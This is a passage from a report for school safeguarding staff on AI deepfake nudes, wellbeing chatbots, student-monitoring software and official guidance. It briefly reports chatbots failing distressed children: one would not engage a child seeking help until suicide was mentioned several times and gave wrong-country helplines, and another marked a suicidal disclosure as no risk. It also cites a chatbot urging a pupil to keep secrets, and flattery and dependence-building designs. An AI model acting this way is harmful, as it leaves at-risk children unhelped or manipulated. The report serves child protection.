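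eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says it succeeds in getting material removed in up to 98% of image-based abuse cases. That figure isn't specific to deepfakes in schools, and no regulator can remove copies saved on private phones. Tes' *Nude and semi-nude images and AI risks* recommends that schools use Take It Down, a free tool that creates a digital fingerprint of the image on the user's own device. Participating companies can use the fingerprint to find copies without receiving the image. But someone must have the file, and in a case like the one in Louisiana the victim may not. Reporting the accounts to the platform is still an option, but staff should record the details first because a report may make the evidence disappear.

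**The victim needs continued support.** A student may cope in the first week and struggle badly in the fifth, when the picture circulates again or the accused student returns. One adult should check on her regularly, tell her what the school is doing, and watch for changes in her eating, attendance and schoolwork. The counsellor should ask directly about suicidal thoughts. If the victim has broken a rule herself, the school can deal with that without ignoring what led to it. Martin was right to tell the Louisiana board that "we can be both victims and perpetrators", but weeks of exclusion left an already distressed girl further behind.

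The mothers in North Carolina say the school and community's response left their daughters isolated, even though the boys face juvenile charges. Prosecuting the students who made an image does not by itself stop the gossip. eSafety suggests that schools writing to parents describe the incident only in broad terms and ask families not to spread the material.

### The student who made it

The student who made the image is usually also a child, and may be 12 or 13. Some think of it as a joke, and eSafety says young people often don't grasp the harm until afterwards. Others do it to humiliate or control someone, or to sell the images. A school may need quite different responses depending on the student's motive.

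England's Department for Education has restructured its guidance on sexual behaviour between children to fit the Hackett continuum, a scale from ordinary behaviour for a child's age to abusive and violent behaviour (*Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response*, 2026). Making a fake nude of a classmate is never ordinary, but it matters whether the student did it once or repeatedly, acted alone or under pressure, shared the image, and used it to threaten anyone. Students who only forwarded the image have also done harm, and UKCIS guidance covers students who simply have an image that another student made.

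Someone should tell the boy responsible plainly that what he did was serious, and find out whether he is safe himself. He may be facing the police, furious parents and threats from other students, so he should also be asked about suicidal thoughts and given a named adult to go to. Staff should leave detailed questions about the image to the police or the safeguarding lead. Once the police have what they need, he can help stop the image spreading by naming the people he sent it to.

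Legal responses vary widely in severity. In September 2026 police in Henderson, Kentucky, charged a middle-school student after finding images of two children, and the student went to a juvenile detention centre (Adams, 2026, *Henderson Student Accused Of Creating Nude Images*). In England, police chiefs want schools and police to put safeguarding first and avoid criminalising children unnecessarily, according to *Guidance* (2024), a summary of the national advice. Australian authorities use diversion programmes, supervised orders, counselling and restorative approaches, in which the student who made the images faces the harm and tries to repair it. That student should meet the victim only if the victim wants to.

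In the CDT survey, 80% of students thought criminal penalties would deter classmates and 65% thought mandatory counselling would. These opinions don't show that either measure works. Counselling is also meant to protect other girls, since the student who made the images will probably return to school with them.

Privacy rules can leave the victim's family thinking that the boy responsible has faced no consequences. The school can usually tell them which arrangements protect her, such as separate classes and buses, without disclosing his disciplinary record.

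### The law in three countries

In the United States, federal law on child sexual abuse images can cover a picture altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct (cited in Thorn, 2025). Not every fake nude meets that definition, so prosecutors often rely on state law. Louisiana is among the states with new laws on AI images. The Take It Down Act, which shares its name with the removal tool, became federal law in May 2025. It makes knowingly publishing sexual fake images a crime and requires social media companies to remove them within 48 hours of a verified request. Companies had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests, so families can now use it. Whether staff must also report a classmate's deepfake to child protection authorities depends on the state.

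In England, "indecent images" of under-18s include computer-made ones that look like photographs, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate commits an offence even without sharing it. Children can be prosecuted from the age of 10. The 2024 advice to schools already treated AI-manipulated abuse images as illegal, although Schools Week presents possessing and distributing them as newly criminal. HCR Law reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds provisions on nudification tools. The act has received Royal Assent, but some sections may take effect later, so schools should check what is in force before telling pupils. According to SWGfL, a British online safety charity, the statutory safeguarding guidance has explicitly covered making or sharing AI-generated nudes since 1 September 2026, and schools must handle them as safeguarding incidents.

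In Australia, creating or distributing a sexual deepfake of someone under 18 is a federal crime, even as a joke. A 2024 law makes it a crime to share sexual material of adults, including teachers and 18-year-old students, without their consent, whether the material is real or fake. The maximum sentence is six years in prison. Under the Online Safety Act, eSafety can order the removal of an intimate image that someone has shared or threatened to share without consent. It often can't remove a non-sexual fake, such as a face swap that mocks a teacher, so schools have to deal with many of those under their own behaviour rules.

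Australia also regulates the apps. According to eSafety's *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat*, companies that breach its standards face penalties of up to A$54.6 million, and seven of the most widely used nudify services have withdrawn from the country or taken steps to comply. Australians had visited those services hundreds of thousands of times a month. Some users will find other apps, but a 13-year-old acting on impulse may be less likely to look for one.

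## Chatbots and monitoring software that schools run themselves

In the Louisiana case, adults found the fake images only after a fight. Some schools pay for a wellbeing chatbot or monitoring software that is supposed to warn them sooner. The monitoring software also scans what students type into programs such as ChatGPT. Both tools can identify a student who would never go to a counsellor, but somebody has to read and interpret their alerts, sometimes in the middle of the night.

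### Talking to Kiwi

The American company Alongside sells a wellbeing chatbot that more than 200 schools in 19 states use, according to KQED (2025). It is for students in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages 9 to 18. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* gives a starting price of about $10 per student per year, so a school of 1,000 would pay around $10,000, far less than a counsellor's salary.

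Students chat with Kiwi, a cartoon llama. Kiwi might suggest that a student who sleeps badly ask their parents for a darker bedroom, and the student might come back later to say whether it worked. Conversations end with an exercise that practises a skill. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, by Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, describes a version from early 2024 that mixed scripted conversations with AI-written lines of sympathy, such as "I understand it must be hard to feel so alone." Unlike most companion apps, Kiwi limits use by closing the chat once a student has sent 60 messages in three hours.

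Cohen and colleagues also describe how alerts worked in that version. Software checked everything the student typed for signs of self-harm, suicidal or homicidal thoughts, abuse and harassment. If it found any, Kiwi said it was concerned that the student was at risk of serious harm and asked whether that was right. A student who answered yes chose from a short list of what was happening, answered questions about how serious it was, saw a crisis line number and wrote a safety plan. Meanwhile, the school's chosen staff received an email and a text message.

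If the student answered no, the school got no immediate alert, and one of the company's clinicians read the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm. Asking the student probably prevents many needless calls to parents, but 24 hours is a long time to wait if the student said no to avoid such a call.

The app's wellbeing questionnaire could also trigger an alert. If a student reported thoughts of self-harm in it, the school received a message naming them, even if they had never mentioned the subject to Kiwi.

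Students learn that their chats are confidential unless someone is at risk. When testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) acted out a crisis, Kiwi told them that the counsellor would see their answers to the structured questions but not the earlier conversation. Elsa Friis, the psychologist who leads Alongside's clinical work, told KQED that the law requires the company to keep chats that lead to a crisis alert, and that parents can request them. A student could easily conclude from Kiwi's explanation that no adult they know will read the chat. Counsellors who introduce the app should correct that impression before students start using it.

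### What counsellors say in Texas and Florida

Corsicana, Texas, has about 6,000 students and six counsellors for social and emotional problems. Margie Boulware, who runs the district's special programmes, told KQED that while students are using Alongside, they aren't queuing outside a counsellor's office. She also valued its screening survey, in which only 24% of students said they had a trusted adult, six points below Alongside's average. The district had never had such figures, and it set up a task force on student mental health and gun violence.

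Boulware's first worry was alerts that arrive while she is asleep. The company requires schools to name staff who will receive them at all hours, including holidays. One came during a Christmas break, and Boulware took ten minutes to see it. By then the principal had called her, and the student had started the assessment. Boulware contacted the chief of police, and the student spoke to a counsellor that afternoon. The system worked because several people received the alert and one of them saw it quickly.

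Brittani Phillips is a counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, with about 360 middle-school students. At about seven one evening, she received a "severe" alert about an eighth-grader, a boy aged 13 or 14. She spent the evening on the phone with his mother and also called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and makes a point of greeting her in the hall. Phillips thinks the episode built trust with the family. She says the chatbot handles break-ups and other "small fires", which leaves her more time for students close to a crisis.

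By February 2026 Phillips had counted 19 severe alerts that school year from 393 active users, and some students had triggered more than one. That is about three a month, few enough for one counsellor to follow up properly.

Phillips told EdSurge that middle-school boys sometimes test whether she follows up on alerts by typing that a relative has touched or beaten them. She takes the student aside and watches his body language to judge whether he meant it. If he was joking and isn't sorry, she tells his parents. She says the number of boys who do this falls every year, perhaps because they learn that somebody is reading.

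Her patience with these boys is sensible, but body language is weak evidence for ruling out abuse. Children who are being hurt often say so and then take it back, so a boy who laughs off "my mom beat me with a pole" could be joking or could be retracting something true. If the message was true, a call home would warn the person he named, so a counsellor who still has any doubt should speak to the child protection authorities before the parents.

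### The company's claims and the independent evidence

Alongside (2025) claimed that 92% of students said Kiwi had helped them handle a daily stressor, that 25% of those with clinically significant anxiety no longer met the criteria after using it, and that 76% of high-risk students reported no suicidal thoughts. The company says the outcome data come from research by Northwestern University.

The Northwestern team's peer-reviewed paper (Cohen and colleagues), published that October, is much more cautious. It gives no figure for students who stopped having suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so even if the 76% is accurate, many of those students would have reported none a few months later without Kiwi. The company Alongside paid for the study, supplied the data and employed two of the authors, though the Northwestern researchers did the analysis themselves.

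The study covered five schools in Texas and New Mexico. Of the 1,114 students who agreed to share their data and filled in the first questionnaire, only 301 completed at least one chat after the introductory session. The researchers then compared students' distress when they joined with their distress later, on a scale from 0 to 40.

| Students measured | Number | Distress at the start | Distress later |
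|---|---|---|---|
| All, after one month | 43 | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| All, after three months | 85 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Most distressed, after one month | 20 | 20.6 | 16.9 |
| Most distressed, after three months | 42 | 21.0 | 17.7 |

Students as a whole improved slightly at one month, but by three months the improvement was no larger than chance could explain. Ten of the 85 had become much less distressed and nine much more distressed. The most distressed students improved more, and their improvement lasted, but high scores usually fall anyway and the study had no comparison group, so the improvement may not be due to Kiwi. The three-month check also took place during exams, which could have raised distress and hidden a benefit.

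Students in the three-month group chatted to Kiwi for an average of about 18 minutes over the whole period, which was probably too little to change much. Friis told KQED that a couple of five-minute chats with Kiwi would translate to days or weeks of conversations with an overstretched counsellor. That may be true if waiting time is counted, but the study provides no evidence that the results are comparable.

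Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, who led the American survey on mental health advice from chatbots, told KQED that products sold to millions of children through schools should have to meet a minimum standard in rigorous trials. A district that can't introduce Kiwi everywhere at once could run such a trial by randomly choosing which schools get it this year and comparing their students' distress, absences and referrals with those of students in schools that must wait.

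Cohen and colleagues' most useful finding for a counsellor may be how much work the questionnaire created at one school. More than 36% of students there reported thoughts of self-harm on it, which overwhelmed the counselling staff, and the school became reluctant to push the follow-up questionnaires. The study averaged about 220 participants per school, so 36% would be around 80 students. Seeing each for half an hour would take one counsellor a full working week.

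### Tests of Kiwi and a service with human coaches

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested Alongside in early 2026, in the same project that found serious faults in consumer therapy apps, and rated its risk "low". When the testers posed as children aged 8, 11 and 15 in crisis, a real person contacted the guardian and the school within 15 minutes, and in the most serious case began a report to the authorities. The institute that ran the tests takes money from industry, including makers of some products it reviews, but says companies have no influence over its findings.

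The tests also found failures. The system marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor glancing at the dashboard could have missed it. Kiwi also wrote at a seventh-grade reading level for everyone, which is difficult for a nine-year-old to read. *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) reports that it struggled to spot signs of eating disorders. This may be partly because eating disorders were not among the dangers that Cohen and colleagues list for the 2024 software. Friis said the company had since improved how the app escalates them, but the ratings predate that change. Until someone repeats the tests, a school with Kiwi should assume that staff, such as those in the canteen, will have to notice when a student is skipping lunch.

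A second service, Sonar, did slightly better, with a "minimal" risk rating. Students text "Sonny", a team of trained human coaches. AI suggests replies and flags concerns, but a person sends every message. Edutopia's *Schools Try AI as Student Mental Health Needs Surge* (2025) reports a price of $20,000 to $30,000 a year. The coaches aren't licensed clinicians, and at busy times one coach may have 30 or more conversations open within an hour. Coaches under that pressure may start approving the AI's suggestions without much thought, which could weaken the human check when students need it most. No peer-reviewed study has evaluated the service.

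Schools should also check which version of a product a test covered. Common Sense Media gave Wysa's consumer app the worst rating, "unacceptable", but did not test the separate version for young people that Wysa sells to schools and health services. Neither the rating nor the existence of a separate version shows whether the school version is safe.

### American helplines for British children

Students may also tell a classroom chatbot that they are distressed. Between December 2024 and August 2025, researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) and the children's rights group 5Rights examined MagicSchool, an American AI product for lessons, and four other tools. According to LSE's *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), children in Britain who told MagicSchool's chatbot about bullying or suicidal thoughts could receive American helpline numbers. In the researchers'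 tests, the chatbot refused to engage with a child seeking help until the child had explicitly mentioned suicide several times.

The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, and 5Rights was campaigning for stricter law at the time, so the result doesn't show how often this happened. But giving a wrong phone number is clearly a fault, and any school can check for it. A member of staff can tell whoever receives the alerts, then log in with a student test account and type that they are being bullied and feel like giving up. If the reply offers a phone number that doesn't work in the school's country, the school should stop using the chatbot with students until the supplier fixes it.

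### A question typed in DeLand, Florida

Monitoring software scans far more of a student's typing than a wellbeing chatbot does. NBCC (2025), the American certification board for counsellors, names Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Securly, Lightspeed and ManagedMethods among the companies that sell it. The programs look for keywords or patterns of behaviour that suggest self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, and in some products a person reviews the flagged text before the school gets an alert.

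On 26 September 2025 Gaggle alerted the sheriff's deputy at Southwestern Middle School in DeLand, Florida, that a student had asked ChatGPT "How to kill my friend in the middle of class", according to The Western Journal's *Florida Boy, 13, Arrested from School After Police Say He Asked ChatGPT*, which draws on local television and People magazine. The deputy arrested a 13-year-old boy. The boy said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. Particle.news' *Florida 13-Year-Old Arrested After ChatGPT Query About Killing Classmate* reports that the authorities did not disclose specific charges and the sheriff's office called the message another "joke" that had caused an emergency.

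The alert gave the deputy the boy's words and enough information to find him quickly. This mattered because nobody should have waited until the end of the lesson to find out whether the question was serious. But the alert could not show whether the boy had a weapon or a plan, or whether he wanted his friend to see the screen. Typing the question to a chatbot did not send it to the friend, though a boy who was "trolling" may well have turned the laptop round to show him.

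The account a message came from also doesn't prove who typed it. FOX 35 Orlando's *3 Volusia County students, ages 11-13, arrested for alleged school shooting threats* reports that in March 2026 deputies in the same county said an 11-year-old had used another student's school account to send shooting threats to seven teachers. The 11-year-old was already in a diversion programme, an alternative to prosecution, for making an earlier threat from someone else's account. Staff who question an account's owner without first checking who used it may be questioning a victim.

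An alert also omits the history behind a threat. Two weeks before the DeLand arrest, Gaggle flagged a message in which a 15-year-old at another school in the county threatened to bring in a gun and shoot a student. Deputies detained him before he boarded the bus home. He admitted writing it and said other students were picking on him, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *2 Florida students accused of school threats blamed them on bullying* (2025). Both the threat and the bullying needed an immediate response, but no alert had mentioned the bullying.

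The arrests reflect the county's policy as much as the software. Ten days before the ChatGPT question, staff at the same DeLand school found, without the help of software, a "kill list" that an 11-year-old had written on a desk because he "was angry and having a bad day". Deputies also arrested him on a felony charge, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *11-year-old arrested after writing threat at school in Deland, officials say*. A year earlier, after a run of hoax threats, the sheriff had promised to make such arrests public.

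The response also depends on who receives the alert. In DeLand it reached a deputy. In Putnam County, Kiwi's alerts reach Phillips, who says the district's other monitoring tools point students towards in-school suspension rather than mental health support. For a possible threat to someone's life, a school needs an officer who can find the student and check for a weapon, and an adult who knows the two boys and can then find out what happened between them. The friend also needs to know adults are dealing with it, and his parents should hear about it from the school before they see a video of the arrest.

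### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate system can produce more false alerts than true ones when few students are in danger. In an invented example, a school has 1,000 students, 20 of whom are in crisis. The software flags 16 of those 20 (80%) and misses four. It also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%). Staff receive alerts about 65 students, and only about one in four of them is in crisis.

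The result depends heavily on the share of students in crisis and the share of other students the software flags by mistake.

| Students in crisis, out of 1,000 | Others wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 5 | 5% | 4 | 50 | 7% |

Real plans to kill a classmate are much rarer than suicidal crises. If one student in the school had such a plan, the same software would produce about 50 false alerts and at most one true alert.

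In the first row, an alert raises the chance that a student is in crisis from 2% to 25%. That is a strong reason to see the student the same day, but a poor reason to punish anyone. The absence of an alert lowers the chance to about 0.4% but doesn't rule out a crisis, so staff who are worried about a student shouldn't be reassured by it. An alert counted as false can still reveal a real problem. For example, a student whom the software flags for a story about death may turn out to have a friend in trouble.

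Schools rarely have figures on how accurate their own monitoring software is. NBCC cites research in which AI tools identified suicide risk with 72% to 93% effectiveness, but those tools analysed social media and health records. A single percentage also doesn't show how many healthy students a program flags. NBCC notes that companies publicise individual successes while data on accuracy and long-term outcomes remain limited. It adds that an essay on depression can trigger an alert, and warns that LGBTQ+ students, English learners and students from low-income families are more likely to be misidentified. A school can keep its own record for a term, noting every alert, what staff found and how long the check took.

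### England's product safety standards

England has gone further than most places in describing how school AI should behave. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards, updated on 19 January 2026 with new sections on mental health, emotional development and manipulation. The standards are aimed mainly at companies that supply schools and are not law. Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’* that the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, pointed to high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm.

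The standards ask products to detect mentions of suicide, self-harm or conditions such as depression, as well as less direct signs of distress, such as phrases like "no one will help", a spike in use at night, a sudden rise in requests for help and a repeated refusal to end a session. The product should then point the student to support or alert the designated safeguarding lead, and always direct the student to a human being. Looking for these patterns as well as keywords addresses the "breadcrumbs" that chatbots tend to miss. Staff will also have to spend time on false alarms, because a pupil revising for a psychology exam at midnight, for example, would show two of the signs by mentioning depression and using the product at night.

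Under the standards, developers should limit dependence by not making products seem like people. A product should not say "I think" or have a name or character that suggests a personality, except in short role-play for a lesson, such as practising French. It should not say "You can trust me" or "No one else will understand". It should have time limits that a student can't get round, and a teacher who overrides one must record why. The safeguarding lead should hear about any student who keeps greeting the chatbot, lingers at the end of sessions or repeatedly shares private matters.

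The standards on manipulation rule out flattery such as "That's a brilliant idea – you should do it!", unjustified confidence, the use of guilt or fear to motivate pupils, and designs that prolong use or push pupils towards paid features. This is the clearest official attempt so far to keep sycophancy out of classrooms. Together with the standards on dependence, these rules would exclude many of the features that make companion apps hard to stop using.

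The standards would also exclude at least the version of Kiwi that Cohen and colleagues studied. Kiwi has a name and a face, says "I understand" and invites children to talk about their feelings, while the standards say products should not prompt or engage pupils in conversations on emotionally sensitive subjects. Alongside sells to American schools, so it doesn't have to meet the standards, but an English school that wants a wellbeing chatbot will face this conflict. The standards also require "non-validating" replies but don't explain the term. This is sound if it means that a chatbot should not endorse a pupil's belief that life is hopeless. If a developer reads it as a ban on sympathy, the chatbot will give the cold replies that child-protection practitioners criticised.

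Monitoring pupils still conflicts somewhat with protecting their privacy. Suppliers should store as little personal information as possible, but also report how much each pupil uses the product and how personal the exchanges are. The standards resolve this for routine reports to teachers by leaving out what the pupil wrote. A teacher may learn that a pupil tells a maths chatbot a lot about home, but will have to ask the pupil for the details.

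The standards are voluntary, so their effect depends on schools asking suppliers to meet them. A school can write them into a contract and ask the supplier to show that it meets each one.

### Earlier warning and its costs

The best argument for both kinds of software is that they find students nobody was worried about. In Alongside's report, 2% of conversations were high risk, and about 38% of the students in them said they had suicidal thoughts. In many cases school staff had not known, according to EdSurge's *Students’ AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (2025). The figures come from the company, but they fit with how few young people tell anyone about such conversations. Students can't get help if nobody has noticed them, but nobody has shown that finding them earlier leads to fewer suicide attempts.

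Students seem to care more about privacy than the lack of parental opt-outs suggests. In Cohen and colleagues' study, schools wrote to all parents, and none withdrew their child from the app or the research, perhaps because they approved or perhaps because few read the letter. But when students were asked to share their data without their names, 45% did not agree. LGBTQ+ students have the most at stake. They seemed to benefit more from Kiwi than others did, though the study had only 15 of them at three months. Some American states require staff to tell parents if a student discloses their sexuality or gender identity, and Common Sense Media warns that parents could find out this way if a student's chat reaches staff.

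NBCC reports that some students avoid looking up mental health information for fear that monitoring software will flag them. Nobody has measured how many do so, and they would be hard to count. These students can easily switch to a personal device and account, because the software covers only school ones. By CDT's figures, most students who talk to AI about personal matters already do so outside school devices and programs, where the software would miss these conversations. When a student moves from a school laptop to ChatGPT on a phone, the software can no longer alert an adult.

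The risk seems smaller with a wellbeing chatbot, because students choose to use it and know in advance that staff will see some messages. Phillips's account suggests that some students are glad that somebody is listening. Students have no such choice about software that scans everything they type, so schools have to justify it by its results, most of which are unpublished. Schools that use it anyway can reduce the harm by telling students plainly what the software reads, sending worries about self-harm to a counsellor and keeping alerts out of disciplinary records unless staff have confirmed a real threat.

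Neither kind of software saves staff time in a crisis, because every serious alert needs a person. Kiwi may handle some of the smaller problems. Common Sense Media advises schools not to use these tools in place of counsellors, and to ask suppliers for their response times and proof that they have tested their procedures. A school can also run its own test by warning the supplier and local police, then having a member of staff type a worrying message into a test account on a Saturday evening and time how long it takes for someone to phone.

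## What guidance tells staff to look for, ask and do

When an alert, a teacher's remark or a worried friend brings a student to a counsellor's attention, somebody still has to talk to the student. Governments, regulators and professional bodies have published a good deal of advice about children and chatbots since 2025, but most of it deals with policies, lessons or warning signs. The most usable questions for that conversation come from advice to therapists, and school staff have to adapt them.

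### Who issued what, and whether it binds

England's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* is the only one of the main documents that binds schools. It is statutory guidance from the Department for Education, so schools must have regard to it. Mowbray Education's summary for schools, *Safeguarding Children Safe in Education September 2026* (2026), explains that schools should do what the text says they "should" do unless they have a good reason not to.

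The other documents are advisory. The Welsh Government's *Generative AI: keeping learners safe online* accompanies a separate statutory document on safeguarding. Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* is a web page for teachers, and *AI companions*, from the Australian regulator eSafety, is an information sheet for educators. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy*, a 2026 article for therapists, followed its two 2025 health advisories, one on AI and adolescents' wellbeing and one on using chatbots and wellness apps for mental health. The EDSAFE AI Alliance's report *S.A.F.E. By Design*, which GovTech summarised, makes policy recommendations.

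| Issued by | Written for | Binds schools? | What it asks readers to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education, England | All school and college staff | Yes | Notice changes, leave diagnosis to trained professionals, tell the safeguarding lead |
| Welsh Government | Schools | No | Establish the facts, check for immediate risk, keep records, involve the student, parents and safeguarding person |
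| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | Teachers | No | Know five warning signs, refer by the school's protocol, tell the family |
| eSafety, Australia | Educators | No | Discuss real and artificial relationships, listen, point students to trusted adults |
| American Psychological Association | Therapists | No | Ask every patient about AI, without judgement |
| EDSAFE AI Alliance | Policymakers, districts and companies | No | Choose and build safer products, and have companies support mandated reporting |

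None of the guidance in the table is binding on counsellors in Ohio or Queensland, but they must still follow local law on reporting abuse and their school's policy on suicide risk, whichever app or chatbot the student was using.

### England and Wales

England's 2026 guidance now includes some chatbots in its list of online contact risks to children. The list covers harmful interaction with other people and "generative AI applications that simulate this", which SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026) takes to include AI companions. A teacher who learns that a chatbot has urged a pupil to keep secrets from her mother can therefore report it much as she would report a stranger who did the same.

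The department also clarified that only appropriately trained professionals should attempt to diagnose mental health problems, according to *Key changes introduced in Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE) 2026* (2026). Other staff should promote wellbeing, notice pupils who are struggling, arrange early support and refer pupils to specialist services where needed. So a form tutor should pass on that a pupil has stopped eating lunch with anyone, but shouldn't write that the pupil is "addicted to AI".

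When the Department for Education consulted on the new edition, 35% of respondents thought its passages on AI were clear enough about managing the risks, 23% didn't, and the rest had no view or said the question didn't apply. Some found the wording too high-level and too dependent on links to other documents. Others worried about schools using AI in place of pastoral support. For a counsellor, the complaint about high-level wording is fair, because the new edition helps staff recognise a chatbot as a possible risk and makes clear whom to tell, but staff still have to work out what to ask the pupil.

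Some of the missing detail is in the department's free training materials, which are not part of the statutory text. HCR Law's *Keeping children safe in the age of AI* (2026) describes four staff modules and a toolkit for school leaders, and reports that the department recommends the module on safe use for all staff. The materials treat "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting AI do one's thinking, as a child protection risk as well as a learning problem, because pupils who turn to AI may turn less to adults and so give staff fewer chances to hear about abuse. The English survey is evidence against a strong version of this claim, since few of the students who used AI for support relied on it alone. But a pupil who talks to friends about some worries could still tell only a chatbot about others.

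HCR Law also reports that any app offering mental health support to pupils must be regulated by the MHRA, Britain's medicines and medical devices agency. A safeguarding lead whose school has a wellbeing chatbot can ask the supplier for proof that it is regulated.

Under the guidance, English schools should now prevent pupils from using their phones throughout the school day, including at break and lunch, with only strictly defined exceptions. A pupil who wants to show the safeguarding lead a worrying chat may therefore not have their phone. It would help if schools decided in advance how a pupil can do this, perhaps by letting the lead return the phone in the office.

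The Welsh advice is shorter and closer to a set of steps. It tells staff to establish the facts, consider whether the learner is in immediate danger, keep records, and involve parents and the school's designated safeguarding person as necessary, with the learner taking part in the discussion where appropriate. The order is sound, but the advice covers everything from scams to fake images and doesn't suggest any questions to ask. Its figures also come from a 2023 report in which Snapchat's My AI was the most popular tool among young people, so a teacher who relied on them now might ask a student about the wrong app.

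### Pennsylvania, Australia and the EDSAFE report

Pennsylvania's page is mostly about lessons. It suggests that teachers hold an open, non-judgemental class discussion about AI companions, have students ask a chatbot the same thing in two ways and compare the replies, and try a companion together as a class. These activities are a reasonable way to teach how the products work, but they are poorly suited to finding out who is in trouble. One suggested topic is what students feel more comfortable asking a bot than a person, and a student who answered honestly in front of the class could regret it for the rest of the year. eSafety warns that young people who turn to companions after bad social experiences may be bullied further if others find out.

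The page also tells educators who see warning signs to refer the student and communicate with the family. It makes no exception for a student who confides in a chatbot because of problems at home. Counsellors should make that exception themselves, as the American School Counselor Association's ethical code expects.

The Australian sheet gives more space to possible benefits. It notes that a companion may help neurodivergent young people practise communicating without fear of rejection, and may be there when no person is available or safe. It is also one of the few sources to mention that a student who is attached to a character may spend too much on paid features. Its most original suggestion is to ask young people what kind of partner they hope to have one day and whether chatting with a bot is moving them in that direction. That question could work with a 16-year-old who is dating a character,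 but it would make no sense to a 12-year-old who talks to ChatGPT about her parents' divorce.

EDSAFE's recommendations will affect counsellors only indirectly. The alliance wants districts to check whether a product could manipulate students or become addictive, as well as whether it works and protects privacy. It also wants states to appoint someone who can help districts judge AI tools. A counsellor on a purchasing committee could use the product checks as a checklist, but they are less useful for helping an individual student.

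### What the American school professions offer

The American School Counselor Association's *ASCA Position Statements*, the collection counsellors are most likely to consult, covers 53 topics, from letters of recommendation to gun violence. None has AI in its title, and the closest is digital technology safety. The association has addressed AI elsewhere, for example in its January 2026 online event.

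This gap is less serious than it sounds, because the collection includes statements on confidentiality, child abuse, suicide risk assessment and threat assessment. The same rules apply to a student who has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts as to one who wrote them in a diary. Counsellors lack help with less clear-cut cases, such as how often a 13-year-old can talk to an AI character before someone should call home. School psychologists in the United States should check the current advice of their own body, the National Association of School Psychologists, before adapting questions from other professions.

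The researchers who ran the American survey of 12- to 21-year-olds recommend that parents, clinicians and other trusted adults ask young people whether they use chatbots for mental health advice. The UCLA Center for Mental Health in Schools (2026) sent this recommendation to its mailing list of over 140,000 in July. The centre used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to help write its own comments on the risks of chatbots.

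### Warning signs that fit almost anything

Pennsylvania's page lists five signs: a student pulls away from family and friends, drops hobbies, has mood changes, gets worse grades, or would rather deal with AI than with people. Teachers would also expect the first four in a student who is depressed, bullied or having a hard time at home.

| Sign | Some other explanations | A question that helps to tell them apart |
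|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Depression, bullying, a quarrel | "Who were you having lunch with last term?" |
| Lost interests | Exhaustion, cost, avoiding a particular person | "What made you stop?" |
| Mood changes | Poor sleep, bereavement, abuse | "When did it start, and what else was going on then?" |
| Falling grades | A learning difficulty, absence, caring for a relative | "Which subject went first?" |
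| Preference for AI | Social anxiety, nobody else to talk to | "What can you tell it that you can't tell people?" |

Staff can learn little from the first four signs about whether a chatbot is causing a student's trouble. Suppose a school has 50 students who are depressed for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and 10 whose trouble is mainly caused by chatbot use. If 70% of each group show all four signs, staff will notice 35 students from the first group and 7 from the second. Chatbots are the main problem for one in six of the students they notice, the same share as among all 60. The signs help staff find 42 students who need a conversation, but they don't help staff tell the two groups apart.

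Seeing several of these signs together doesn't help much either. Depression alone commonly brings withdrawal, lost interests, low mood and poor schoolwork, so a student with four of the five signs may have depression that has nothing to do with AI.

The fifth sign does mention AI, but staff can rarely observe it. They usually learn of it because a student says so, perhaps as a joke. Even if the student does prefer a chatbot, that doesn't show whether the preference or the trouble with other people came first. A student may well prefer a chatbot because her classmates mock her every day, and then the mockery is the urgent problem.

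Staff who watch for falling grades can also miss heavy AI use. A student who relies heavily on an AI assistant may hand in better homework than before while learning less and sleeping badly, so her marks may not drop until an exam. A widening gap between homework and supervised work is probably a better sign of heavy AI use than a fall in both, but it doesn't show whether she also confides in the chatbot.

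A separate list appeared in Tes, where Michael Green, a visiting professor of education at the University of Greenwich, told schools to watch for five signs:

- a pupil who calls a chatbot a friend or a source of emotional advice
- withdrawal from peers, or reluctance to share online activity
- language that seems unusually polished, repetitive or "bot-like"
- reliance on AI for reassurance as well as for study
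- despair or hopelessness connected with conversations online

These signs relate more directly to the problem, and Green rightly describes them as a prompt for "gentle inquiry", not proof of harm. The last needs attention the same day, whether or not it is connected with AI. The sign about language is the weakest, because pupils pick up phrases from teachers, videos and each other, a pupil who is learning English may have memorised formal sentences, and some autistic pupils have always spoken formally. The word "friend" is also a poor guide, as the teenagers' Reddit posts showed.

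Staff who blame AI too early may miss abuse. According to the English guidance, a mental health problem can be a sign that a child has been abused or is at risk of abuse. If a counsellor decides the problem is too much time on an app, a girl who uses it to avoid thinking about her stepfather's abuse may go home with only a screen-time limit.

Never asking about AI is also a risk. The complaint over Sewell Setzer's death mentions no adult who asked which app was keeping him awake. A student can be in trouble without showing signs, as Adam Raine's family found. Whenever staff talk with a student who seems to be struggling, they should ask about AI as routinely as they ask about sleep, and listen to the answer without expecting it to explain everything.

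### Questions borrowed from therapists

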